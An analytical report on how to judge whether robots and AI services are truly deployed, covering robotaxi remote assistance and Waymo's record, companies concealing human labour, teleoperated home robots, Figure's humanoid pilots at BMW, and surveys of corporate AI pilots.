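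The companies refused in different ways. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its numbers could mislead because companies don't measure assistance in a standard way. This is a fair objection to comparing companies, but a common definition such as California's would largely resolve it. Waymo called both the frequency and its ratio of operators to vehicles trade secrets, although the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet.

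Tesla said in its letter that remote staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the system then limits it to 10. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for someone to reach it on foot. This is teleoperation, though at low speed. Tesla didn't disclose how often it happens, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rare or routine.

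Waymo has a much narrower tool, which lets specially trained American staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in its letter that nobody had used the tool outside training. The other five companies told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles at all.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for basing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences. Concern about this practice is bipartisan. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate it.

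Markey's case rests partly on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional reported 300 from the vehicle to the agent, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figure. According to research cited by the senator's office, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres in that time. But the same delay matters much less when an agent is studying a picture of a parked car, and the office concedes that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance. When the agent only gives advice, it is more useful to know whether the car checks the road again before acting than to know the latency.

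All seven companies claim that their systems would reject dangerous advice. In response, Senator Markey's office cites a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The case shows that the car's own checks can miss a bad suggestion, though not how often this happens.

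When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the findings on 31 March, the senator also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance.

### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance is cheap because cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are built to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request for confirmation before crossing.

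Waymo (2026) gave the regulator a timeline in a filing of 30 January. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. The total includes cars held up by traffic, so not every stop involved a dark signal. For comparison, the figure for the third quarter of 2026 averages about 1,760 stops a day across California, probably counting stops of 30 seconds or more.

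A made-up example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and request help at a quarter of them, the agents receive 100 requests a minute and keep up. If the cars request help at half the signals, 200 requests arrive each minute, and at first the queue grows by 60 a minute. The waiting cars then block junctions, which probably leads other cars to request help more often.

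The effect on emergency services is less clear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a regulator's conference on 9 January acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The later filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, which is a different count from the number of obstructions.

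Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Brooks sees the confirmation request as a leftover from early testing that Waymo should have removed before it had so many cars. He quotes Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that they could usually handle them. But fewer checks also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so the next large power cut will be a useful test of how the cars behave at dark signals.

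More staff would have helped, but they would have had little to do on most other days. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. So the number of available staff can limit the number of cars on the road, even when every car can drive itself. Brooks asks what would happen in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the support workers would have their own families to look after. An average of 206 miles between stops doesn't measure performance in such an emergency, because it comes mostly from ordinary days.

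### Is a car with remote helpers driverless?

Brooks and Waymo disagree less about the facts than about the word. Brooks's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-driving car takes its passengers where they want to go with no further human control, from inside the car or from a distance.
2. Waymo's cars call on distant people in situations they can't handle.
3. Those people tell the cars what to do.
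4. Therefore Waymo's cars are not self-driving in the sense that people originally expected.

Brooks is probably right about what most people expected when carmakers made their promises in the 2010s, but he goes too far in saying that remote help falls short of level 4. As Waymo points out in its letter, SAE International's standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A level 4 system may therefore take advice, but it must be able to reach a safe state without an answer. Waymo maintains that its cars can pull over without help if they lose contact, so the cars that waited in dark junctions are a more serious objection than the use of remote agents.

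Waymo acknowledges that its cars use human help but emphasises that many requests are only precautions. However, its cars stopped 161,824 times in California in three months. Even if half of those stops would have resolved themselves, the cars needed help about 80,000 times.

The companies' strongest reply is that agents advise the cars but don't control them. Waymo's agents can suggest a path, and the system decides whether and how to follow it. In the letter's example, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path. No agent steers or brakes, and an agent whose advice takes several seconds could not prevent a collision anyway. But the school-bus case shows that advice can determine what a car does. Brooks describes another case from his own street, where a Waymo repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery lorry with an overhanging load, and he walked at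 the car to make it back up. It eventually turned round and left, and he infers that a person had redirected it. If he is right, a person made that decision, although the car did all the driving.

Waymo's service is "driverless" in the sense that no human controls the car from moment to moment, but it relies on human judgement. It still counts as an operational deployment because Waymo's agents answer requests from a common pool.

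For a forecaster, whether the intervention rate is falling matters more than whether a system is called autonomous. Human help is temporary if it becomes rarer as the software improves, but it is a permanent expense if it grows in proportion to miles driven. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that requests don't grow one-for-one with miles, but it gave no figures. In California, however, Hubbard finds that stops occurred at a rate of 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Miles rose by 18% between those quarters, and stops rose by about as much.

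Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and driving conditions changed between them because Waymo resumed freeway trips at the end of July after a pause of more than two months. Its software may have improved while its cars drove on different roads, which would leave the overall rate of help requests flat. Some kinds of request may also have become more or less common even though the overall rate held steady. Still, the rate is the only public measurement here, and it doesn't support the claim that help is becoming rarer.

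According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by early 2026. The software has evidently got better at passing obstacles relative to its other problems. But Motional withheld the total number of interactions, so we can't tell from these percentages whether people help its cars less often overall.

Brooks expects the intervention rate to decide whether robotaxis make money. The February figures suggest that remote agents' wages alone will not decide it. If an agent costs an assumed $40 an hour, including overheads, and each hour supports 34 rides, remote assistance costs about $1.20 a ride. Doubling the number of agents would add another $1.20 a ride. That would hurt a company with thin margins, but a driver's pay is a much larger part of an ordinary fare.

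Empty driving increases the number of stops per ride. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% between the two quarters while its miles rose, so stops per 100 rides went up from about 3.3 to 4.0 even though stops per mile didn't change.

Brooks's argument is stronger when he counts all the people who keep the cars running. Waymo pays gig workers on an app called Honk around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. Other people tow, clean and charge the cars. A taxi driver does most of these jobs as part of the shift. In its letter, Waymo describes its remote agents as a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet. The most informative figure would therefore be total hours of human work per ride, reported every year, but no company has published it.

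### Workers whom customers and investors didn't know about

Robotaxi companies acknowledge that remote staff help their vehicles, even if they won't disclose how often. Other companies have concealed human work or described it so vaguely that customers and investors could not have known its extent.

Nate was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that artificial intelligence completed purchases on almost any shopping website. He raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in a Philippine call centre, filled in the orders by hand. If the allegations are true, a customer could have bought a hundred items without a problem and learned nothing about the software, because people were completing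 the purchases.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In a settled order in January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that Presto had claimed its system eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. The SEC also found that Presto had at first used another company's speech technology without disclosing it. It ordered Presto to stop breaking the rules but did not fine the company. Unlike the product in Nate's alleged scheme, Presto's was partly automated, and the fault lay in how the company described it to investors.

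Amazon's Just Walk Out is harder to judge. Cameras and shelf sensors record what shoppers pick up, and the system charges them after they leave. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that workers in India had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. After the story spread in April 2024, Amazon called it inaccurate and said that staff mainly labelled data to improve the system, that they checked only a small minority of visits, and that nobody watched shoppers live. Both sides agree that people reviewed some purchases, but they disagree about how many, and neither has published records that would settle it.

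The legal risk in these cases comes from false statements, not from using human workers. Many companies have people do a task by hand while they learn how to automate it, and this can be a sensible way to test demand. But a forecaster who sees only the finished orders may mistake evidence that customers want the service for evidence that a machine can provide it.

### Teleoperated robots in the home

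The robot company 1X was more open about its use of human operators when it began taking orders for NEO, its humanoid household robot, in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. If NEO could not do a chore by itself, the owner could schedule a 1X employee to operate it remotely and see through its cameras. The company promised controls, such as keeping the operator out of certain areas of the home. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, and an operator controlled it for every chore she saw.

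Given those terms, NEO's launch is evidence about demand and hardware. People put down money for a robot that a stranger might sometimes control in their home, and the hardware was good enough to attempt the work. Delivery numbers would show how many homes have the robot, but not how much it does on its own. To measure that, 1X would have to publish the share of hours the robot works without an operator and the chores it does in that time.

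In January 2026 Brooks described remote operators as part of every humanoid company's plans for work in customers' homes. Figure's September trials are newer evidence that a robot can do some chores without an operator, but a company that sold the same robot as a service would have to decide how to handle failed runs. If an operator stepped in to fold the last towel, the household couldn't tell from the folded towels that the robot had needed help.

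## Pilots: what factory and company trials show

A factory manager who hosts a robot pilot can see which engineers stand beside the robot and count the parts it loads. The public learns much less. It depends mostly on announcements from a developer that wants customers and a host that wants to look modern, and these often leave out the figures that would show whether the robot is worth having.

### What a pilot adds and what it hides

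In a pilot, the machine has to fit into work that other people designed. BMW Group reports that when it tried humanoid robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, it had to involve its specialists in computer systems, occupational safety, process management and shop-floor logistics early on. A company can film a robot placing a metal part without these specialists. Factory work also brings unplanned problems, such as a bent part or a rack left at an angle, and months of shifts wear out joints that survive an afternoon of filming.

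Managers also find out whether the staff will work alongside the machine. BMW reports that its employees took great interest in the robot and that it soon became a natural part of the working day. This is the employer's account, and a survey of the workers would be stronger evidence.

Cost is the hardest thing to learn from outside. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, cites a study by the firm NEXERY that puts a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million koruna, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. Suppose a robot costs $160,000 and works for 16,000 hours before it wears out, which comes to $10 an hour. If one of the developer's engineers, at $80 an hour, stands by each robot, the total is $90 an hour. If one engineer looks after 20 robots, it is $14. A robot that works at 60% of a person's pace needs an hour and 40 minutes to do an hour of the person's work, which raises the cost of that work to $150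 or $23. Whether the same robot is worth buying could therefore depend on its pace and the number of robots per engineer, and companies rarely publish either figure.

A developer can hide the problem by charging the host little or nothing during the trial. The choice of task can also make the robot look better than it would elsewhere. BMW chose its body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new equipment. That was a sensible place to start, but success there is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in a plant that has never used one.

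### Figure 02 at Spartanburg

Figure and BMW announced their agreement in January 2024. That year Figure's second robot, Figure 02, spent several weeks at BMW's Spartanburg plant putting sheet-metal parts into fixtures. BMW Group called the test successful but said that no Figure robots remained at the plant and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any back. In November, BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) relayed a claim from a new video that the robot was making up to 1,000 placements a day.

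The founder then described more work than the robots were doing. In February 2025 Brett Adcock wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for its first commercial customer. Del Rey (2025) checked this with BMW for a Fortune article, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*. A spokesman replied that only one robot worked at a time, outside production hours, practising picking up and placing parts. Some time in March, robots began doing the same job during live production, still one at a time. BMW wouldn't say how many robots it had on site, and neither company has disclosed what BMW paid.

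Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment, which BMW counts as ten months. The robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robots then welded them. Figure's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars.

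These totals are consistent. Three parts for each of 30,000 cars makes 90,000. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which matches Figure's "six months of daily runtime". So if one robot ran at a time, the 11 months included only about half a year of daily work. The robot handled three of the thousands of parts in each car counted in the headline.

The robot handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of 72 parts, or 24 complete sets, an hour. That is one set every 150 seconds and 720 parts a shift, well below the 1,000 a day claimed earlier. Figure's requirement was a set every 84 seconds, or about 43 an hour, so the robot averaged 56% of the required pace over its recorded runtime.

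The robot may have met the 84-second requirement whenever there was work to do, since its runtime may include waiting for the welding robots or for a stopped line. The shortfall therefore doesn't prove that it was slow. But at one set every 84 seconds, the fixture would have needed about 429 sets in a ten-hour shift, and the robot supplied 240 on average, so either the line ran more slowly or somebody else loaded the rest.

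| Measure | Figure's target | What Figure or BMW published |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a full cycle | 84 seconds | No measured time; the totals imply 150 seconds, including any waiting |
| Time to load the parts | 37 seconds | No measured time |
| Cycles with all three parts correctly loaded | Over 99% per shift | No measured rate |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | None per shift | No count |
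| Number of robots used | No target | No total; one at a time in early 2025, according to BMW |
| A person's speed at the same job | No target | No figure |

Some news coverage reported the targets as results. Komersant Ukrainian's *The robots worked at the BMW plant for less than a year* gave an average cycle of 84 seconds and accuracy above 99%. At that average, 1,250 hours of continuous work would have produced about 160,000 loaded parts, not 90,000. By contrast, heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* correctly presented the numbers as goals.

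With 240 cycles a shift, the goal of 99% accuracy would still allow about two bad loads per shift. To also meet the target of no interventions, the robot would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself. Figure reported its failures in the 2026 home trials, so the lack of a similar count for BMW is a noticeable gap.

The heise report also mentions that a person normally does this job, so the 84-second requirement is probably close to a pace people can keep, although neither company has confirmed this. A fair comparison would put a person on the same fixture for the same shifts and count the waiting time for both.

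Figure describes one failure in detail. The robot's forearm broke down more often than any other part, because the designers had packed wrist joints, cables and a circuit board into a small space that was hard to cool. For the next model, Figure 03, they removed the board and connected each wrist motor directly to the main computer. Engineers would struggle to find such a fault in a short demonstration, which is a good reason to run a pilot even if the host never buys a robot.

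BMW also concluded that movements the robot had learned in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than expected. This is evidence that humanoid robots can work outside staged demonstrations. But Figure then retired the whole Figure 02 fleet and took the robot back to its headquarters, and neither company's account mentions a successor at the welding fixture. By the tests for telling the stages apart, this was a pilot, which is also BMW's word for it, though Figure calls it a deployment.

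### From welding parts to sorting them

In June 2026 BMW announced a new project at Spartanburg with Figure 03. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes the job as sequencing. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them in a trolley. An automated vehicle then carries the trolley to the assembly line, where workers need the parts in the order the cars arrive. This is harder than loading the same three parts, because the robot has to find the right part among unsorted ones. BMW says the job is common in car factories.

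Sources use different names for this stage of Figure 03's work at BMW. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) calls it a deployment in its headline, while Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls it the "first demonstration" of Figure 03 doing logistics work at the plant. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, developers work in parallel at the plant and at Figure, and change the robot based on what they find on the factory floor. That sounds like a prototype becoming a pilot. The earlier 1,250 hours are weak evidence of Figure 03's reliability, since both the robot and the task have changed.

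BMW first compared the robots with people in August, but gave no figure. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" but that development is moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. A slower robot may still be worth using if it is cheap and can work at night, but BMW can't yet replace workers on this job one for one.

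### Other factory humanoids

Figure's competitors range from companies with paying customers to companies with little more than a date.

| Robot and host | Latest public status | Stage | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 at BMW, Spartanburg | Sorting parts since June 2026, slower than people | Prototype or early pilot | Carscoops |
| AEON, from Hexagon, at BMW, Leipzig | Test in December 2025, with the pilot planned for summer 2026 | Pilot, if it began on time | BMW Group |
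| Apollo, from Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz, Berlin | Tests of moving materials inside the plant | Prototype or pilot | Centrum.cz |
| Atlas, from Boston Dynamics, at Hyundai | Pilot in October 2025, with regular use planned from 2028 | Between pilot and deployment | Centrum.cz |
| Calvin, from Wandercraft, at Renault | Ten robots planned by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later | Plan | Centrum.cz |
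| Optimus at Tesla | Factory space cleared for production | Plan for production | Carscoops |

The American company Agility Robotics has a stronger claim to operational deployment than any company in the table. Its robot Digit moves containers in warehouses and factories. Verdict's *Agility Robotics to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI in $2.5bn deal* reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for customers including the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian factories and the logistics company GXO. That is 52 times the runtime of Figure 02 at BMW, or about 33 years of full-time work for one person. Agility supplied the total, which doesn't measure how many containers Digit moved or how often people helped.

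Agility advertised "proven, active commercial deployments" when it announced its merger, but The Robot Report described Digit as in commercial trials. Both could be right if some customers had signed regular contracts and others were still testing.

It is also unclear whether a factory needs a humanoid. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the New York Times that such robots can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. Brooks expects usable robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. Carmakers' best argument for humanoids is that most of their buildings were designed around people, so a machine that fits human aisles and shelves could save them an expensive rebuild. A pilot tests this argument only if the host company also prices a simpler machine for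 the same job.

### Orders, shipments and working robots

Agility claims more than $300 million in orders over several years for its next model, Digit v5, but the orders depend on contractual milestones, so customers may not have to pay if Agility misses them. In July 2026 the company was still preparing to launch the model commercially, according to Evertiq's *Agility Robotics to go public through merger with Churchill Capital* (2026).

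Agility Robotics had net sales of $1.8 million, according to its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). If spread over five years, the orders would bring in $60 million a year, about 33 times as much. The orders are good evidence that large companies want a robot like this if it meets their conditions, but not that it already does.

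Counts of sites need the same care, because a customer can commit to a robot that hasn't arrived. Crowe reports that Agility said it had deployed Digit at nine customer sites, but Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities". Deutscher (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* that Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The company's regular accounts should now make it easier to see whether the orders turn into sales.

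Production figures are closer to real use, but they still measure how many robots are built rather than how much work they do. The Robot Report described the 15,000th robot from the Chinese company AGIBOT as a milestone in "deployment", although the robot had just been produced. A finished robot may go to a warehouse, a research laboratory, a trade fair or a customer who tries it for a week. Tesla provides even weaker evidence of use. It stopped making two car models in part of its California factory to make room for Optimus, which shows that the company is serious about building the robot but not that anyone has a use for it.

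Outsiders can at least check Renault's plan. It calls for a 35-fold increase in a year, from ten Calvin robots to 350, at a company that already runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots and describes human dexterity as irreplaceable. If Renault has fewer than ten Calvins at work in early 2027, a forecaster should largely discount the planned 350. If it has ten, the forecaster should next find out how many hours they work.

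Some companies testing these robots have a financial interest in the supplier. Renault has a stake in Wandercraft, Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, and Mercedes-Benz has put tens of millions of euros into its partnership with Apptronik. A host that profits when its supplier looks successful has a reason to keep a mediocre robot in its factory. Its order is still some evidence, because it may know the robot better than anyone else does, but an order from a company with no stake would be stronger evidence.

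### Did 95% of company AI pilots fail?

Companies run far more software pilots than factory pilots. The best-known statistic about software pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The paper reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or code. News stories soon turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots fail.

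The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. It found that 60% of organisations had evaluated a tool built for a particular business task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never tried such a tool. These figures imply that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production (5 divided by 20), a failure rate of 75% for pilots.

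Even that figure is uncertain. If the percentages rest on the 52 interviews, about ten organisations had run a pilot and about three of them had succeeded. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%. The organisations weren't a random sample either, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This definition excluded modest savings and benefits that nobody had measured yet. But an enthusiastic manager's opinion could be enough to meet it, because the evidence came from interviews and not from company accounts.

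The headline figure also excludes the most popular products, general tools such as ChatGPT, because they mainly help individuals and seldom show up in profits. Around 40% of organisations had deployed such tools, and employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. A company could therefore count among the 95% even if most of its staff used a chatbot every day.

Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends systems that learn and remember, which agents are supposed to do. This interest is a reason to want an independent check of the numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong. It is believable that many specialised tools stall between a trial and regular use, which is the report's more modest finding. Lavin and colleagues describe the same trouble at the handover from researchers to product teams. The exact figure of 95% deserves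 very little weight, especially now that the tools of early 2025 are well out of date.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect from AI on earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit, stayed at 37%.

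That 37% is far above NANDA's 5%, mainly because the questions differ. McKinsey counted even small effects of AI on profit, while NANDA looked for marked effects from specialised tools. Both rely on what managers report. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it too has an interest in the subject.

The flat profit figure has several possible explanations. Companies may have spent their savings on the agents themselves, or the benefits may take more than a year to appear in their accounts. Some firms that began scaling agents may already have been in the 37%, in which case their profits could have grown without changing the share. Managers may also have expanded their use of agents because competitors were doing so. The survey supports a forecast that large companies will use more agents, but it gives little support for predicting that more companies will soon profit from them.

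### How to recognise a pilot that is turning into a deployment

The most convincing sign that a pilot has become a deployment is a repeat order at full price, with no refund clause or stake in the supplier attached. The company that hosted the pilot has seen failures that the public hasn't, and it is now spending from an ordinary budget. For software, the equivalent is a renewal after the trial rate has ended, preferably for more users.

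A second site shows that the first one wasn't special, because the new plant has different racks and floors, and managers who didn't champion the original trial. BMW's project in Leipzig uses a robot from Hexagon, so it doesn't count as a second site for Figure. It shows that BMW is still interested in humanoids but is also still comparing suppliers.

A second task matters most for humanoids, because their makers justify the high price by promising that one machine can do many jobs. Figure has partly met this test by moving from welding parts to sequencing. It would fully meet the test if the same model did both jobs and the host could switch between them without weeks of new training. A second task is weaker evidence if the robot has stopped doing the first.

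The machine should also run without the developer's staff, including anyone who operates or corrects it remotely. The host's technicians can then restart it after a fault, and its cost per hour gets closer to what other customers would pay. There is no public figure for how many engineers stood by at Spartanburg, so a forecaster who could ask BMW only one question about the new project might ask who restarts the robot during an ordinary night shift.

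## Evidence that a service is operating: the robotaxi record

Outsiders can learn much more about a robotaxi service than about a robot on a factory's night shift. The cars drive on public streets where anyone can count them, riders post about their trips, and several governments require operators to report vehicles, miles or crashes. These sources sometimes disagree, so a forecaster needs to know which to trust most.

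### Ranking the signals

The strongest evidence comes from legally required filings. A company must submit them in bad quarters as well as good ones, and it can lose a permit for reporting false figures. Waymo reports rides, miles and collisions to California's Public Utilities Commission, and robotaxi operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These filings can still mislead readers, mostly because of how they define terms and what they leave out. California counts any contact as a collision, however minor, and Tesla withholds its written descriptions of some crashes as confidential business information.

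The second source of evidence is independent counts. Enthusiasts log the robotaxis they ride in, and some people check public registers every day. These counts can reveal when a company exaggerates, but they miss cars that nobody has reported, and enthusiasts may ride mainly where the service is best.

Safety and insurance data rank third. They show how well a service works and also whether it exists, since a fleet can't build up a claims history without driving. But the company usually supplies the mileage figures and often the analysts, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers the company picks for comparison.

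Paid use over a year or more shows that customers keep spending their own money. It ranks fourth because companies choose when to publish the figures and seldom announce a fall in rides. Permits rank fifth. They show that officials allow a service, but a company can hold a permit and hardly use it. Company statements about performance are weaker still, and announced plans are weakest because a company can easily announce a plan and later abandon it.

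The order is a rule of thumb. Audited accounts, for example, are company statements, but they deserve more trust than a volunteer's spreadsheet because misstating them can bring legal penalties.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch article. A tenfold rise in about two years means rides doubled roughly every seven months.

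Both figures come from Waymo, but California's filings allow a rough check. Hubbard reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles out of at least 3,800 nationwide, so California has about 55% of the cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo would have given about 520,000 rides a week nationally in July and August, and 650,000 in September. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so "more than 500,000" is believable but not conservative.

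Herger's own estimate is 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week. He starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scales up by fleet size. But all of California, including Los Angeles, averaged under 1.3 million a month in July and August. The 1.4 million was probably a statewide figure, and the mistake nearly doubled the national estimate.

Service area is a better measure of Waymo's growth than the number of cities. Waymo opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought it to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger mentions 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14 and notes that San José would make 15. All these counts give the same weight to Phoenix, with over 500 cars in 350 square miles, and Tampa, with a few dozen cars in 50 square miles. In October Waymo announced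 nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Some riders also appear to use the service habitually. In June Waymo (2026) introduced an invitation-only membership that gives its most frequent riders faster pickups and 10% credit on their trips for a monthly fee. A company would be unlikely to sell this to people who ride once for the novelty. The number of members who renew would be much better evidence of habitual use than the launch.

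### Signs of strain

September was Waymo's busiest month ever in California, but rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, to 4.08 million. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, down from 315,000 in June. In September they were 50% higher than a year earlier, but only 8% higher than at the previous peak in April. The increase over the year suggests the service is still growing fast, but growth at the pace since April would be about 20% a year.

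The weak summer coincided with Waymo's pause in freeway trips, and freeway problems have since returned. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

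The next California filing will therefore probably show shorter trips, and perhaps fewer. City-street service continues, so Waymo is still in operational deployment, but under narrower operating conditions than in October.

The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger also rose, from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the freeway pause left the cars badly spread out. The first explanation would be the most worrying for the business.

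The same filing lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, but this increase doesn't show that the service tripled. Waymo withholds the number of trips in each tract, and the new list covers the same 18 counties that the regulator had just approved. Even a legally required filing can therefore describe where a company intends to operate rather than where it already does.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district then reported at least 19 illegal passes in one autumn, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in December, and federal accident investigators opened their own case in January 2026. The whole fleet runs the same software and so repeats its mistakes, which makes it a little unfair to compare the fleet with a single human driver, who would lose their licence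 after 19 such passes.

Nobody outside Alphabet knows whether Waymo makes money in any city. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of its other young businesses, so an increase in rides could mean either that the service is profitable or that its losses are growing.

### How safe are the cars?

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 collisions per million miles. The drop is too large to be chance, and extra empty miles can't fully explain it, because collisions per ride also fell, by 29%. But we can't tell from one good quarter whether the software improved or the cars drove on easier roads, and we can learn little about injuries from a count that includes every scrape.

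The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes, matched to the same places and the same types of road and vehicle. They then sorted the crashes into 11 types.

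The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury (95% interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76–98%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

Waymo updates its figures every quarter without peer review. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the results for 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026:

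| Type of crash | Waymo's result against human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 (82% fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 15 against about 404 expected (96% fewer) |

The junction result is the same as in the peer-reviewed study even with almost five times the mileage, so a lucky start is unlikely to explain it.

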